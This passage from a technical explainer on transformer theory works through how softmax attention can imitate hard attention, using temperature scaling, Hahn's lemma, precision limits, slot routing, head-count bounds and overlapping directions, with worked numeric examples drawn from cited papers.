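Jerad and colleagues found a similar conflict between position and content in small transformers that they trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. One task was to decide whether a string begins with an "a", which requires finding a token at any distance. Models without position encodings stayed perfect up to an average length of 470, compared with 147 to 403 for RoPE, depending on the base. RoPE did better than no encoding at six of the seven bases tested when the task was to decide whether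 the string ends with an "a". A third task combines both skills by asking whether an "a" comes directly before a "b" anywhere in the string. RoPE did worse on it at every base, although a previous-token head should help. These RoPE models rotated every pair of coordinates, whereas the constructions in the same paper leave some coordinates unrotated to select by content.

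## How closely softmax can imitate picking one token

On long inputs, even a score gap of 1 is far too small for softmax to concentrate its weight on one token. Suppose a head sees 1,000 positions, the target scores 1 and all the others score 0. Softmax gives the target a weight of $e/(e+999)$, or about 0.003. That is $e$ times the weight of any other token, but the other 999 tokens together receive 99.7% of the weight.

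### A bound on the error, and a temperature that controls it

With a gap of $\gamma$, each wrong position has at most $e^{-\gamma}$ times the target's weight, so with $n$ visible positions the wrong ones together have less than $n e^{-\gamma}$. The target loses exactly the weight that they gain. Adding up the differences between hard and soft weights over all positions counts this amount twice, which gives

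$$\sum_j \left|\alpha_j^{\text{hard}} - \alpha_j^{\text{soft}}\right| \le 2n e^{-\gamma}$$

*The Transformer Cookbook* credits this bound to Edelman and colleagues. The bound equals 736 in the example above, which tells us nothing because the sum can never exceed 2. It is useful only when $\gamma$ exceeds $\ln n$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 positions.

Dividing all scores by a temperature $\tau$ turns a gap of $\gamma$ into a gap of $\gamma/\tau$. Suppose the values are bits, 0 or 1, and no input is longer than $N$ tokens. The retrieved value then differs from the target's bit by at most $2N e^{-\gamma/\tau}$. Setting this equal to 1/4 and solving for $\tau$ gives

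$$\tau = \frac{\gamma}{\ln(8N)}$$

Multiplying $W_Q$ by $1/\tau$ has the same effect as dividing the scores by $\tau$, so the architecture doesn't need to change. For $N = 1{,}000$ positions and a score gap of $\gamma = 1$, the multiplier is $\ln 8000$, or about 9, and it raises the target's weight from 0.003 to $8000/8999$, or 0.89. The actual error cannot exceed the weight on the wrong positions, which is about 0.11.

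As long as the gap stays the same, longer inputs need only a slightly larger multiplier. Doubling the input length $N$ adds 0.7 to the multiplier, and a million tokens need a multiplier of 15.9.

### Rounding the retrieved value

An error of at most 1/4 is small enough for an FFN to remove. A retrieved 0 arrives as a number no larger than 1/4, and a retrieved 1 as a number no smaller than 3/4. Two neurons are enough to map these ranges to exactly 0 and 1:

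$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac14\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac34\right)$$

Between 1/4 and 3/4 the function rises in a straight line, but no retrieved bit falls in that range.

Symbols can be recovered the same way, one coordinate at a time. Suppose position 10 of A C A B D A C D C A must fetch the C at position 7 using one-hot addresses. Without scaling, position 7 gets a weight of 0.23. Multiplying the scores by $\ln 80$ (about 4.4) raises its weight to 80/89 and gives each other position 1/89. The retrieved vector, with coordinates in the order A, B, C, D, is then (0.04, 0.01, 0.92, 0.02), and the FFN rounds it to (0, 0, 1, 0). The next layer therefore receives the exact vector for C, so errors do not build up from one retrieval to the next.

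### How much scaling each address code needs

The formula $\ln(8n)/\gamma$ gives a multiplier for each of the address codes in the previous section:

| Code | Smallest gap for 100 positions | Multiplier for 100 positions | Multiplier for 10,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Nearly orthogonal | at least 0.75 | at most 8.9 | at most 15.1 |
| Circle | 0.002 | 3,400 | 57 million |
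| Layer-norm hash | 0.00000002 | 330 million | $6 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Parabola | 1 | 6.7 | 11.3 |

These multipliers allow for the worst case, in which all the wrong positions tie just below the target. That is what happens with one-hot addresses, but the parabola's scores fall with the square of the distance from the target. Even without any scaling, a target well inside the input gets a weight of

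$$\frac{1}{1 + 2\left(e^{-1} + e^{-4} + e^{-9} + \dots\right)} \approx 0.56$$

This weight is practically the same for ten positions as for a million, because distant positions add almost nothing to the sum. The two tokens next to the chosen one get a weight of 0.21 each.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, turn this observation into a general lemma. If the scores fall by at least $\gamma$ with every step away from the target, and no value is larger than $v_{\max}$ in absolute terms, then hard and soft attention differ by at most

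$$4e^{-\gamma}\,v_{\max}$$

The length $n$ no longer appears because a geometric series now bounds the weights of the wrong positions, and its sum stays finite however many terms it has. A multiplier of 3 therefore keeps the parabola's error below 0.2 at every length, and the target's actual weight is 0.91. The same argument helps with the circle, since a cosine is close to a parabola near its peak. For 100 positions, a multiplier of a little over 900 gives the target three quarters of the weight, although the necessary multiplier still grows with $n^2$.

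A second lemma covers the case where the value is the position number $j$ itself, which has no fixed upper limit. With scores $\gamma(2tj - j^2)$ and $\gamma \ge 1$, the head outputs the target $t$ with an error of at most $\tfrac32 e^{-\gamma}$. The error stays small because the attention weights shrink faster than the distances from the target grow, and errors on the two sides of the target partly cancel. A head can use this to turn an average into a count. At position 10 of the example, the transformer can compute that 0.4 of the visible tokens are A's. With the query $30 \cdot (0.4,\ 0.1)$ and the keys $(2j, -j^2)$, the scores are $3(8j - j^2)$, and the head outputs 4 with an error of at most 0.075.

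Selecting the most recent of several matching tokens takes much more scaling, because recency changes the scores only slightly. If matching tokens score at least 1 higher than non-matching ones, Yang, Chiang and colleagues reach the same error of $4e^{-\gamma}$ by adding $j/(2n)$ to the scores and then multiplying by $2\gamma n$, or by adding $-1/j$ and then multiplying by $\gamma n^2$. For $\gamma = 3$ and 1,000 tokens, these multipliers are 6,000 and 3 million. A model that generates text needs the second version, with the current position $i$ in place of $n$.

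The same method makes the two-headed previous-token construction work with softmax. The head that looks for the last even position uses the scores

$$6n\left(\frac{(-1)^j}{2} + \frac{j}{2n}\right) = 3n(-1)^j + 3j$$

In a ten-token input, the query at position 10 scores position 10 at 60, position 8 at 54 and position 9 at −3, so softmax puts 99.8% of the weight on position 10. The other head attends to position 9, and the FFN selects between the two positions as before.

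### Why something has to grow with the input

In every working construction so far, something grows with the length of the input. It may be the multiplier, the width of the vectors or the numbers in the position embedding. A lemma that Michael Hahn proved in 2020 explains why this is unavoidable. As Yang, Chiang and colleagues restate it, the lemma has four premises:

- The attention is soft.
- Neither the number of weights nor their values depend on $n$.
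- The operations at each position are Lipschitz continuous, which means that they can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most a constant factor.
- The position embeddings are bounded, so their entries stay below a fixed size at every length.

Under these conditions, changing one input token changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by $n$ ($O(1/n)$).

The argument is easiest to follow for heads without a mask. The vocabulary is finite and the position embeddings are bounded, so the vectors entering the first layer are bounded as well. Fixed weight matrices turn them into bounded queries and keys, and all scores lie within some range of width $\delta$ that does not depend on $n$. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, derive what this means for each attention weight:

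$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le \alpha_{ij} \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Changing one token therefore changes a head's output at any other position by only $O(1/n)$. Because the FFN is Lipschitz, it enlarges this change by at most a constant factor. In the next layer, the changed token's position differs substantially but again has a weight of only $O(1/n)$, and every other position differs by $O(1/n)$. The constant grows with each layer, but the number of layers is fixed, so the change at the other positions remains $O(1/n)$.

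Retrieval requires the output to move from at most 1/4 to at least 3/4 when the target's bit flips from 0 to 1, which is a change of at least 1/2. A bound of $C/n$ on the change makes this impossible once $n$ is larger than $2C$. With average-hard attention, one token can change the output by a constant amount at every input length.

A softmax transformer can get the right answer by a margin that shrinks as the input length $n$ grows, as Chiang and Cholak's network for PARITY does. But Yang, Chiang and colleagues point out that such a network is hard to use as a component. If the next component needs inputs that are clearly 0 or 1, it cannot work with two values that differ by $1/n$.

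There are four ways round the lemma, each of which gives up one of its conditions or changes the arithmetic behind it.

### A temperature that depends on length

Lowering the temperature widens the range of scores from $\delta$ to $\delta/\tau$, so the largest possible weight becomes $e^{\delta/\tau}/n$. For one token to get three quarters of the weight, $1/\tau$ must be at least $\ln(0.75n)/\delta$. So $1/\tau$ must grow at least logarithmically with $n$ for any code with bounded queries and keys. Logarithmic growth is also enough when the gap is constant, by the formula $\tau = \gamma/\ln(8N)$, but codes with shrinking gaps need faster growth.

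When the values are averages or other fractions, an FFN cannot round the error away, and it carries over into the next layer. Yang, Chiang and colleagues analyse what happens if one takes any average-hard transformer, keeps its weights and replaces its attention with softmax at temperature $\tau$. If the vectors entering a layer are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the vectors leaving it are off by at most

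$$K x_{\max}\left(n e^{-\gamma/\tau} + \frac{x_{\max}}{\tau}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

Here $x_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger), and $K$ is a constant. The first term is the new error from using softmax. The second is the old error, which a lower temperature makes worse, because sharper attention also reacts more strongly to small mistakes in the scores. But the new error shrinks exponentially as $1/\tau$ grows, while the old error is multiplied only by $1/\tau$ in each layer. A low enough temperature therefore always works, and it satisfies

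$$\frac{1}{\tau} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}}{\gamma}\right)$$

If the smallest gap between scores is $1/n^2$ and the input vectors grow at most polynomially in $n$, multiplying the scores by a factor of order $n^2 \log n$ keeps the final error below any chosen inverse power of $n$. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the result is more reassuring for shallow constructions than for deep ones.

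The main drawback is that the same weights no longer work for every length unless the model receives the input length. In a model that generates text, each position $i$ can use $i$ instead of $n$, but a standard attention layer has a fixed temperature. The designer has to add the dependence on length to the architecture or put the necessary number into the position embedding.

### Rounding and limited precision

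Rounding can help, as it did for the RoPE heads with a certified range. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the wrong positions' weights round to zero once the scaled gap is more than about 104. Softmax is then identical to average-hard attention, apart from rounding when it divides the weight among ties. With one-hot addresses, a multiplier of 104 would be enough for this at any length.

But fixed precision also limits the number of addresses. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that a vector needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits in total to distinguish $n$ positions, so either the width or the number of bits per coordinate has to grow. They prove that if the number of bits grows like $\log n$, softmax transformers can reproduce the outputs of average-hard ones exactly. Their construction uses different weights and a different temperature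 for each length, although a simple algorithm can compute them. Whether one fixed set of weights could do the same remains open.

An FFN can also do the rounding, as it does for single bits. The difficulty is that the cost rises steeply with the number of possible values. Rounding to $p$ bits produces a staircase with $2^p$ steps, and a ReLU network with $\ell$ layers of $m$ neurons can produce at most $(2m)^\ell$ straight pieces. Yang, Chiang and colleagues conclude that

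$$(2m)^\ell \ge 2^p$$

For 16 bits, one layer would need at least 32,768 neurons, and two layers would need at least 128 each. If $p$ grows like $\log n$ and the depth stays fixed, the width must grow like a power of $n$.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) allow only the values −1, 0 and 1 in the residual stream. They write positions in binary, so a longer input needs more coordinates but not more precise ones. After each attention step, an FFN moves every coordinate that is within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that value. The FFN can remove both the softmax error and the error from rounding the attention weights.

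They sharpen the attention by multiplying both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by a constant $c$, which multiplies the scores by $c^2$. For inputs of up to $N$ tokens and keys with $d_{\text{key}}$ coordinates, it is enough that

$$c^2 \ge \sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}\,\ln(96N)$$

With 65,536 tokens and 128 coordinates, $c$ is about 13.3 and the scores grow by a factor of 177. A factor of 11.3 cancels the division by $\sqrt{128}$ in the score formula, and the remaining 15.7 is the logarithm. All these numbers fit into bfloat16. The network must be larger, though, because its width and depth both grow like the logarithm of the input length, and the correction step doubles the number of layers. With 96 layers, as in GPT-3, their general construction for running programs handles 65,536 tokens.

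Low precision can also break a construction outright. The layer-norm hash relies on every address having the same length, but rounding the coordinates changes the lengths slightly, and a neighbour's address can end up longer than the target's. Brösamle and Eckstein computed where this first makes a query match the wrong position:

| Number format | First position that fails | Position that scores higher |
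|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 6 |
| 16-bit floating point | 8 | 7 |
| 32-bit floating point | 61 | 60 |
| 64-bit floating point | 7,875 | 7,874 |

No multiplier can repair this. A lower temperature only makes the head more certain of the wrong token.

In one experiment, numerical precision did not seem to limit small trained models on long inputs. Brösamle and Eckstein trained six-layer transformers to imitate a Sudoku-solving algorithm step by step, and the models failed on the longest sequences, which ran to 16,384 tokens. Switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit activations made almost no difference, but adding two layers solved the problem. The researchers ran most settings only once.

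### Layer normalization as an amplifier

With $\varepsilon = 0$, there is no limit to how much layer normalization can magnify a small difference, so the Lipschitz condition fails.

The 1,000-position head from the start of this section gives an example. Its output is almost entirely the average of the wrong tokens, but a second head with zero queries and keys can compute the plain average of all the bits for comparison. If the target's bit is 1 and at least one other bit is 0, the output of the original head is slightly larger than the plain average. If the target's bit is 0 and at least one other bit is 1, it is slightly smaller. The sign of the difference therefore reveals the target's bit, although the difference can be as small as 0.0000017. (If all the bits are equal, the difference is zero, but then the plain average is the answer.)

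*The Transformer Cookbook* gives a recipe for magnifying such a difference. Store each number together with its negative, so that the mean of the vector is zero. If every coordinate is at least $\delta$ in absolute value, an FFN can clip them all to $\pm\delta$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \delta) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \delta) - \delta$$

Layer normalization then turns every coordinate into $+1$ or $-1$.

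The recipe has to clip every slot of the residual stream, so each slot can then hold only a sign. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, a common setting in software, layer normalization can multiply a difference by at most $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or about 316. The 0.0000017 would become about 0.0005, and for longer inputs the output would shrink towards zero again.

### Position embeddings that grow

The parabola works at every length with a multiplier of 3 because its position embedding contains $j^2$, which has no upper limit. The range of scores grows with the input's length, so the bound on the attention weights no longer forces them towards zero.

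Larger position embeddings and lower temperatures can largely replace each other. If the position embedding contains $n$, a construction can multiply its queries by $n$ instead of lowering the temperature to $1/n$. Yang, Chiang and colleagues state most of their results in both forms. The previous-token head needs embedding entries as large as $n$, and constructions that turn averages into counts need entries as large as $n^3$, which is a billion for 1,000 tokens. Low-precision formats cannot store such numbers exactly, so using the same weights at every length requires precision that grows with the input.

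### How trained heads lose sharpness

Trained models mostly use softmax at a fixed temperature, and the range of their scores is modest. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models a file of computer code about 4,000 tokens long and measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each head. The difference averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. At the end of such a file, the bound $e^\delta/n$ limits a head with a range of 5.7 to giving a single token at most about 7% of its weight. But heads differ widely, and the largest range in the smaller model was 14.8. At that value, the bound rules out full concentration only beyond about 2.6 million tokens.

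To see the effect on a task, they trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. On larger sets the attention spread out and accuracy fell. They then tried an adaptive temperature, which estimates from the entropy of the attention weights (a measure of how spread out they are) how far to lower the temperature, without changing any of the trained weights. The results are averages over ten training runs:

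| Items in the set | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | 98.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The improvement is statistically significant on all sets of 64 or more items but never reaches four percentage points. One reason is that on large sets the correct item often does not have the highest score, and sharper attention then puts more weight on the wrong item. Larger sets also tend to contain more items close to the maximum, so the gap probably shrinks. In the constructions, by contrast, the correct position scores highest by design, and temperature is the only problem.

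Adaptive temperature helped more when the model could learn to use it. Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 30 tasks that involve carrying out algorithms in text, and the version with adaptive temperature did better on nearly all of them. Adding it only after training did not work well on these tasks. Their numbers often take up several tokens, so putting all the weight on one token is not the right goal.

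A simpler option is to let the temperature fall as $1/\log n$, as the theory suggests for heads with a constant gap. Yang, Chiang and colleagues cite experiments by Chiang and Cholak (2022) and Nakanishi (2025) in which this improved performance on inputs longer than those in training.

Even a constant multiplier on attention scores can help if it is applied from the start of training. Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, trained language models with all attention scores multiplied by 2.5, regardless of text length. In a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on 315 billion tokens, the average score on seven language benchmarks rose from 55.8 to 58.0. A version that learned a temperature for each layer reached only 56.7. After further training on longer texts, the model with the constant multiplier outperformed the standard one by a relative 17% to 82% on long-context tasks, with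 the largest gains in retrieval and in learning from examples in the prompt.

It is unclear why this helps, since training could have enlarged $W_Q$ by the same factor. One possible reason is that these models normalize their queries and keys, which makes it harder for training to sharpen attention through larger weights. Sharper attention was not always better. In the version with learned temperatures, performance dropped when Ram and colleagues let the temperature fall below about 5, compared with 11.3 in the standard model. Applying the multiplier of 2.5 to a finished model and training it a little further also helped, but less than using it from the start.

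## Copying the selected token into a free part of the vector

Once a head has put its attention weight on the right position, the value matrix $W_V$ selects chosen coordinates of the vector there, and the output matrix $W_O$ adds them to chosen coordinates of the vector at the current position.

Take the previous-token head in A C A B D A C D C A. Suppose the vector at each position has four coordinates for the one-hot code of its own token, followed by an empty slot of four more. (The position code needs further coordinates, left out here.) With $I$ as the 4 × 4 identity, the matrices are

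$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Position 7 holds a C, and the token before it is an A. If $e_A$ and $e_C$ are the one-hot codes, hard attention changes the vector at position 7 as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} e_C \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ e_A \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} e_C \\ e_A \end{pmatrix}$$

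If $W_O$ wrote into the first four coordinates instead, position 7 would end up with $e_C + e_A$. Position 3, which holds an A preceded by a C, would end up with the same sum, so no later layer could use these coordinates to distinguish the two positions.

Only the product $W_O W_V$ affects the result, so Yang and colleagues leave $W_O$ out of their recipes. Besides copying a token unchanged, the product can map each symbol's one-hot code to any other, so a head can apply any function of a single token while moving it.

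### Rearranging coordinates without extra layers

A ready-made component seldom finds its inputs in the coordinates it was designed for. The routing lemma in *The Transformer Cookbook* deals with this by multiplying the rearrangement into the neighbouring weights. If a matrix $R$ rearranges the input of an FFN and a matrix $L$ rearranges its output, the combination is again an FFN, with weights

$$W_1' = W_1 R, \qquad b_1' = b_1, \qquad W_2' = L W_2, \qquad b_2' = L b_2$$

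(The third formula in the *Cookbook*'s proof contains $L W_1$, which is a misprint.) For attention, the new matrices are $W_Q R$, $W_K R$ and $L W_V R$.

For example, the AND neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ has $W_1 = (1\ \ 1)$. If the bits are in coordinates 3 and 7 of an eight-coordinate vector, the first matrix becomes

$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a $W_2'$ whose only nonzero entry is in row 8 sends the answer to coordinate 8. This takes no additional neuron or layer. $L$ and $R$ can also duplicate coordinates, scale them or set them to zero.

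Two whole transformers can run side by side in the same way. Each gets its own block of coordinates, and zeros in the weight matrices keep it from reading or writing the other block. Yang and colleagues prove this only for transformers without layer normalization, which would let one block rescale the other.

### Writing each slot once, and clearing it

If layers write only into empty slots, each one can read the results of all earlier ones, like a line of a program. Yang and colleagues' recipe for checking whether brackets are properly nested needs four slots:

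| Line | Component | What it writes at position $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embedding | $o_i = 1$ for an opening bracket, $-1$ for a closing one |
| 2 | First attention layer | $b_i$, the average of $o_1, \ldots, o_i$ |
| 3 | First FFN | $e_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(-b_i)$ |
| 4 | Second attention layer | $t_i$, the average of $e_1, \ldots, e_i$ |

A string passes if $b$ and $t$ are both zero at the last position. For the string `)(`, the last position holds (1, 0, 0, 1/12). Here $b$ is zero because there are as many opening as closing brackets, but $t$ is 1/12 because a bracket closed before it had opened.

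The drawback of the rule is that the vector needs a new slot for every intermediate result. To reuse a slot, an FFN has to subtract the old content. It can do so because $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = -x$. Adding these neurons to an FFN cancels its residual connection altogether:

$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} W_1 \\ I \\ -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_1' = \begin{pmatrix} b_1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} W_2 & -I & I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_2' = b_2$$

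Adding the old vector $x$ to the output then gives what the original FFN would have produced without a residual connection. This takes two extra neurons per coordinate, and clearing a single slot requires them only for that slot.

To replace a slot's old content $u$ with new content $v$, an attention head has to write $v$ into a spare slot first. If it wrote $v$ directly into the occupied slot, the FFN would receive only the sum $u + v$. The FFN then adds $v - u$ to the occupied slot and $-v$ to the spare one, which leaves $v$ in the occupied slot and zero in the spare. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads in trained models also clear space by writing the negative of what they read.

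### Two heads and one slot

Several heads in a layer can fetch different tokens at once. Whether their order survives depends on where they write. Suppose one head fetches a bit $a$ and another a bit $b$:

| $a$ | $b$ | Separate slots | Same slot | XOR | First and not second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

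XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, depends only on the sum $s = a + b$, so an FFN can compute it from the shared slot as $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$. "First and not second" has different values in the two middle rows, but $s = 1$ in both, so no FFN of any size can compute it from the shared slot. If the bits are in separate slots, an FFN can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$.

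A shared slot is enough if the heads write with different strengths. If the second head doubles its bit, the slot holds $a + 2b$, which takes the values 0, 2, 1 and 3 in the four rows. But each additional bit needs twice the strength of the one before, which also magnifies its softmax error.

*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) describes a similar loss when a task depends on more quantities than there are heads. One head then has to represent several quantities, so different inputs produce nearly the same vector, and the FFN has to distinguish between those inputs.

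### What two heads can do without an FFN

The head requirements for the two tasks are reversed if no FFN follows and the model only compares a weighted sum of the final coordinates with a threshold. "First and not second" then needs one head and XOR needs two. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) show that a single head can compute exactly those functions that compare a weighted sum of the input bits with a fixed number. GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorem, and the proof checker Lean verified it. A single head can therefore compute "first and not second", which is equivalent to $a - b > 1/2$, provided that position embeddings distinguish the two bits. It can't compute XOR because no such comparison is equivalent to XOR.

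In the proof, a fixed extra token reads the bits. Its softmax output, after the final weighted sum, is a fraction $N/D$. Both $N$ and $D$ are a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits, and $D$ is positive because it is a sum of exponentials. So $N/D > \theta$ exactly when $N - \theta D > 0$, which again compares a weighted sum of the bits with a fixed number.

Two heads have different denominators, and this makes XOR possible. If $c$ is the number of 1s among two bits, the score

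$$\frac{96}{c+2} - \frac{36}{c+1} - 13$$

equals −1, 1 and −1 for $c = 0$, 1 and 2. A head gets the denominator $c + 1$ if the exponentials of its scores are 1/2 for the extra token, 1/4 for each 0 and 5/4 for each 1. Raising the 1/2 to 3/2 gives $c + 2$. The values come only from the extra token. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, use denominators of this kind to compute the parity of $k$ bits with $k$ heads. They also prove that $k$ heads can't handle $k + 1$ bits, however wide the vectors or precise the numbers, and that almost all functions of $n$ bits need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads.

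More computation after attention reduces the number of heads needed. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a polynomial and shows that computing the parity of $n$ bits requires the polynomial's degree times the number of heads to be at least $n$.

### More than a list of skip-trigrams

The same effect limits a popular way of interpreting the weights of small models. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer without FFNs as a model of adjacent token pairs plus several sets of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form A … B C, where an earlier token A and the current token B together change the probability that C comes next.

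Suppose the only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter from the first three. In a list of skip-trigrams, each earlier letter makes a fixed contribution $w$ in favour of T over F when the current token is Q, and the contributions add up, along with a constant $k$ for Q itself. The list would need

$$w_A + w_C + k > 0, \quad w_B + w_D + k > 0, \quad w_A + w_D + k < 0, \quad w_B + w_C + k < 0$$

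This is impossible, because the first two left-hand sides have the same total as the last two.

Two heads can do this. The first gives B a score of 20, C and D a score of 10, and everything else 0. Attending to C raises T, attending to D raises F, and attending to B has no effect on the output. The second head gives the score of 20 to A instead of B and reverses the effects of C and D.

| Visible letters | First head | Second head | Prediction |
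|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | attends to C, raises T | attends to A, no effect | T |
| A D Q | attends to D, raises F | attends to A, no effect | F |
| B C Q | attends to B, no effect | attends to C, raises F | F |
| B D Q | attends to B, no effect | attends to D, raises T | T |

B can turn off the first head because softmax weights add up to 1, so any weight on B is taken away from C and D. Elhage and colleagues mention that the attention pattern depends on all visible tokens for this reason. But a list of the effects of each pair of tokens doesn't show this dependence, and someone reading only the entries for C and D would miss when they apply.

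A single head selects and copies separately, so the current word affects how much the head attends to an earlier word but not what it copies from that word. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

### Replacing several heads by one

Separate heads don't have to be in the same layer. Yang and colleagues replace a layer with $H$ heads by $H$ layers with one head each and add up the results at the end. Merging the heads into one is much harder, because each head divides by its own total.

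*Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) considers $d$ heads that each choose between two key-value entries and whose outputs are added together. An equivalent single head needs $2^d$ entries, so replacing 12 heads takes 4,096 entries instead of 24. Allowing an error of less than 1/2 doesn't help if the bound must hold for all queries, but far fewer entries can give a good approximation when the queries stay within a small range.

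A retrieval task shows a different reason to use two heads. The input contains two tokens $u$ and $v$, then the number 1 or 2, and at a fixed final token the model must output $u$ if the number is 1 and $v$ if it is 2. Rajaraman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, if only a linear readout follows, two narrow heads can do this but one head of any width can't. Hsu and Xu note that one head is enough if the model may answer at the position of the number. There, the query can depend on which token to fetch. Someone designing a lookup should therefore get the address to the querying position before the lookup starts.

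### The cost of narrow heads

Real transformers usually split the width $d$ of the residual stream among $H$ heads, so each head can copy at most $r = d/H$ independent coordinates. This is a minor limitation, because several heads can attend to the same position and copy different parts of the vector. For example, copying a full vector of 512 coordinates takes eight heads of width 64.

Selection is harder to divide up, because each head applies softmax to its own scores before the outputs are added. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, study this with nearest-neighbour lookup. Given a vector $y$ and several candidates $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, all of length 1, the head must return the candidate closest to $y$. Since

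$$\|x_j - y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x_j \cdot y$$

the closest candidate has the largest dot product with $y$. A hard-attention head of full rank, with $r = d$, solves the task for any number of candidates by setting $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to the identity.

A head of rank $r < d$ compares the candidates along only $r$ directions, while the task depends equally on all directions. Amsel and colleagues prove that even for two candidates, getting the error below $\varepsilon$ requires at least roughly $(d/r)^{1/\varepsilon}$ heads. If the required error is small enough relative to $1/d$, the required number of heads grows exponentially with $d - r$. For a more complicated target built from many such lookups, they prove that low-rank layers need either exponentially many heads or exponentially large weights even to get below a constant error.

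A second layer can help. A random head of rank 1 picks the closer of two candidates slightly more than half the time, so many such heads can choose it by majority vote. But the sum of their outputs mixes the two candidates in unknown proportions, so Amsel and colleagues attach a short label to each candidate in extra coordinates. With labels (1, 0) and (0, 1), for instance, those coordinates of the sum would contain the number of votes for each candidate. The second layer then looks up the winner by its label. This takes on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ heads, and the proof covers only two candidates. The researchers conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size works for every number of candidates, whatever its depth.

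They also trained standard transformers, including FFNs, on sets of 16 points in 64 dimensions. Here each point had to find the one farthest from it. With one layer, only full-rank heads learned the task accurately. More layers helped the low-rank models, but the best of them did no better than the worst full-rank model, which had 80 times fewer attention parameters. (This comparison leaves out some five-layer models that seemed to have trouble training.)

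Low rank also hurts performance when transformers fit a linear regression to examples in the prompt. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that models of various sizes fail at this unless the head width is close to the input dimension. It proposes full-rank scoring matrices that need less computation.

Narrow heads have advantages for other tasks. According to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), splitting a fixed number of query and key coordinates among many heads can let a layer store more relations between tokens, because the relations interfere less. The circle, parabola, layer-norm hash and binary codes also fit easily into a head of width 64. The proven weakness therefore matters much less for constructions that look up an address than for those that match arbitrary vectors by similarity.

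### Slots that overlap

If the residual stream is too narrow for separate slots, a construction can give each item its own direction instead of its own coordinates. Three bits fit into two coordinates if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$u_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The stored vector is the sum of the directions whose bits are 1, and its dot product with $u_1$, $u_2$ or $u_3$ reads the corresponding bit. Different directions have a dot product of −1/2, so the readings interfere:

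| Stored bits | Readings | After the FFN |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The FFN applies $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ to each reading, which recovers the bits exactly unless all three are 1. When all three are 1, the directions cancel, so the vector is the same as for three 0s.

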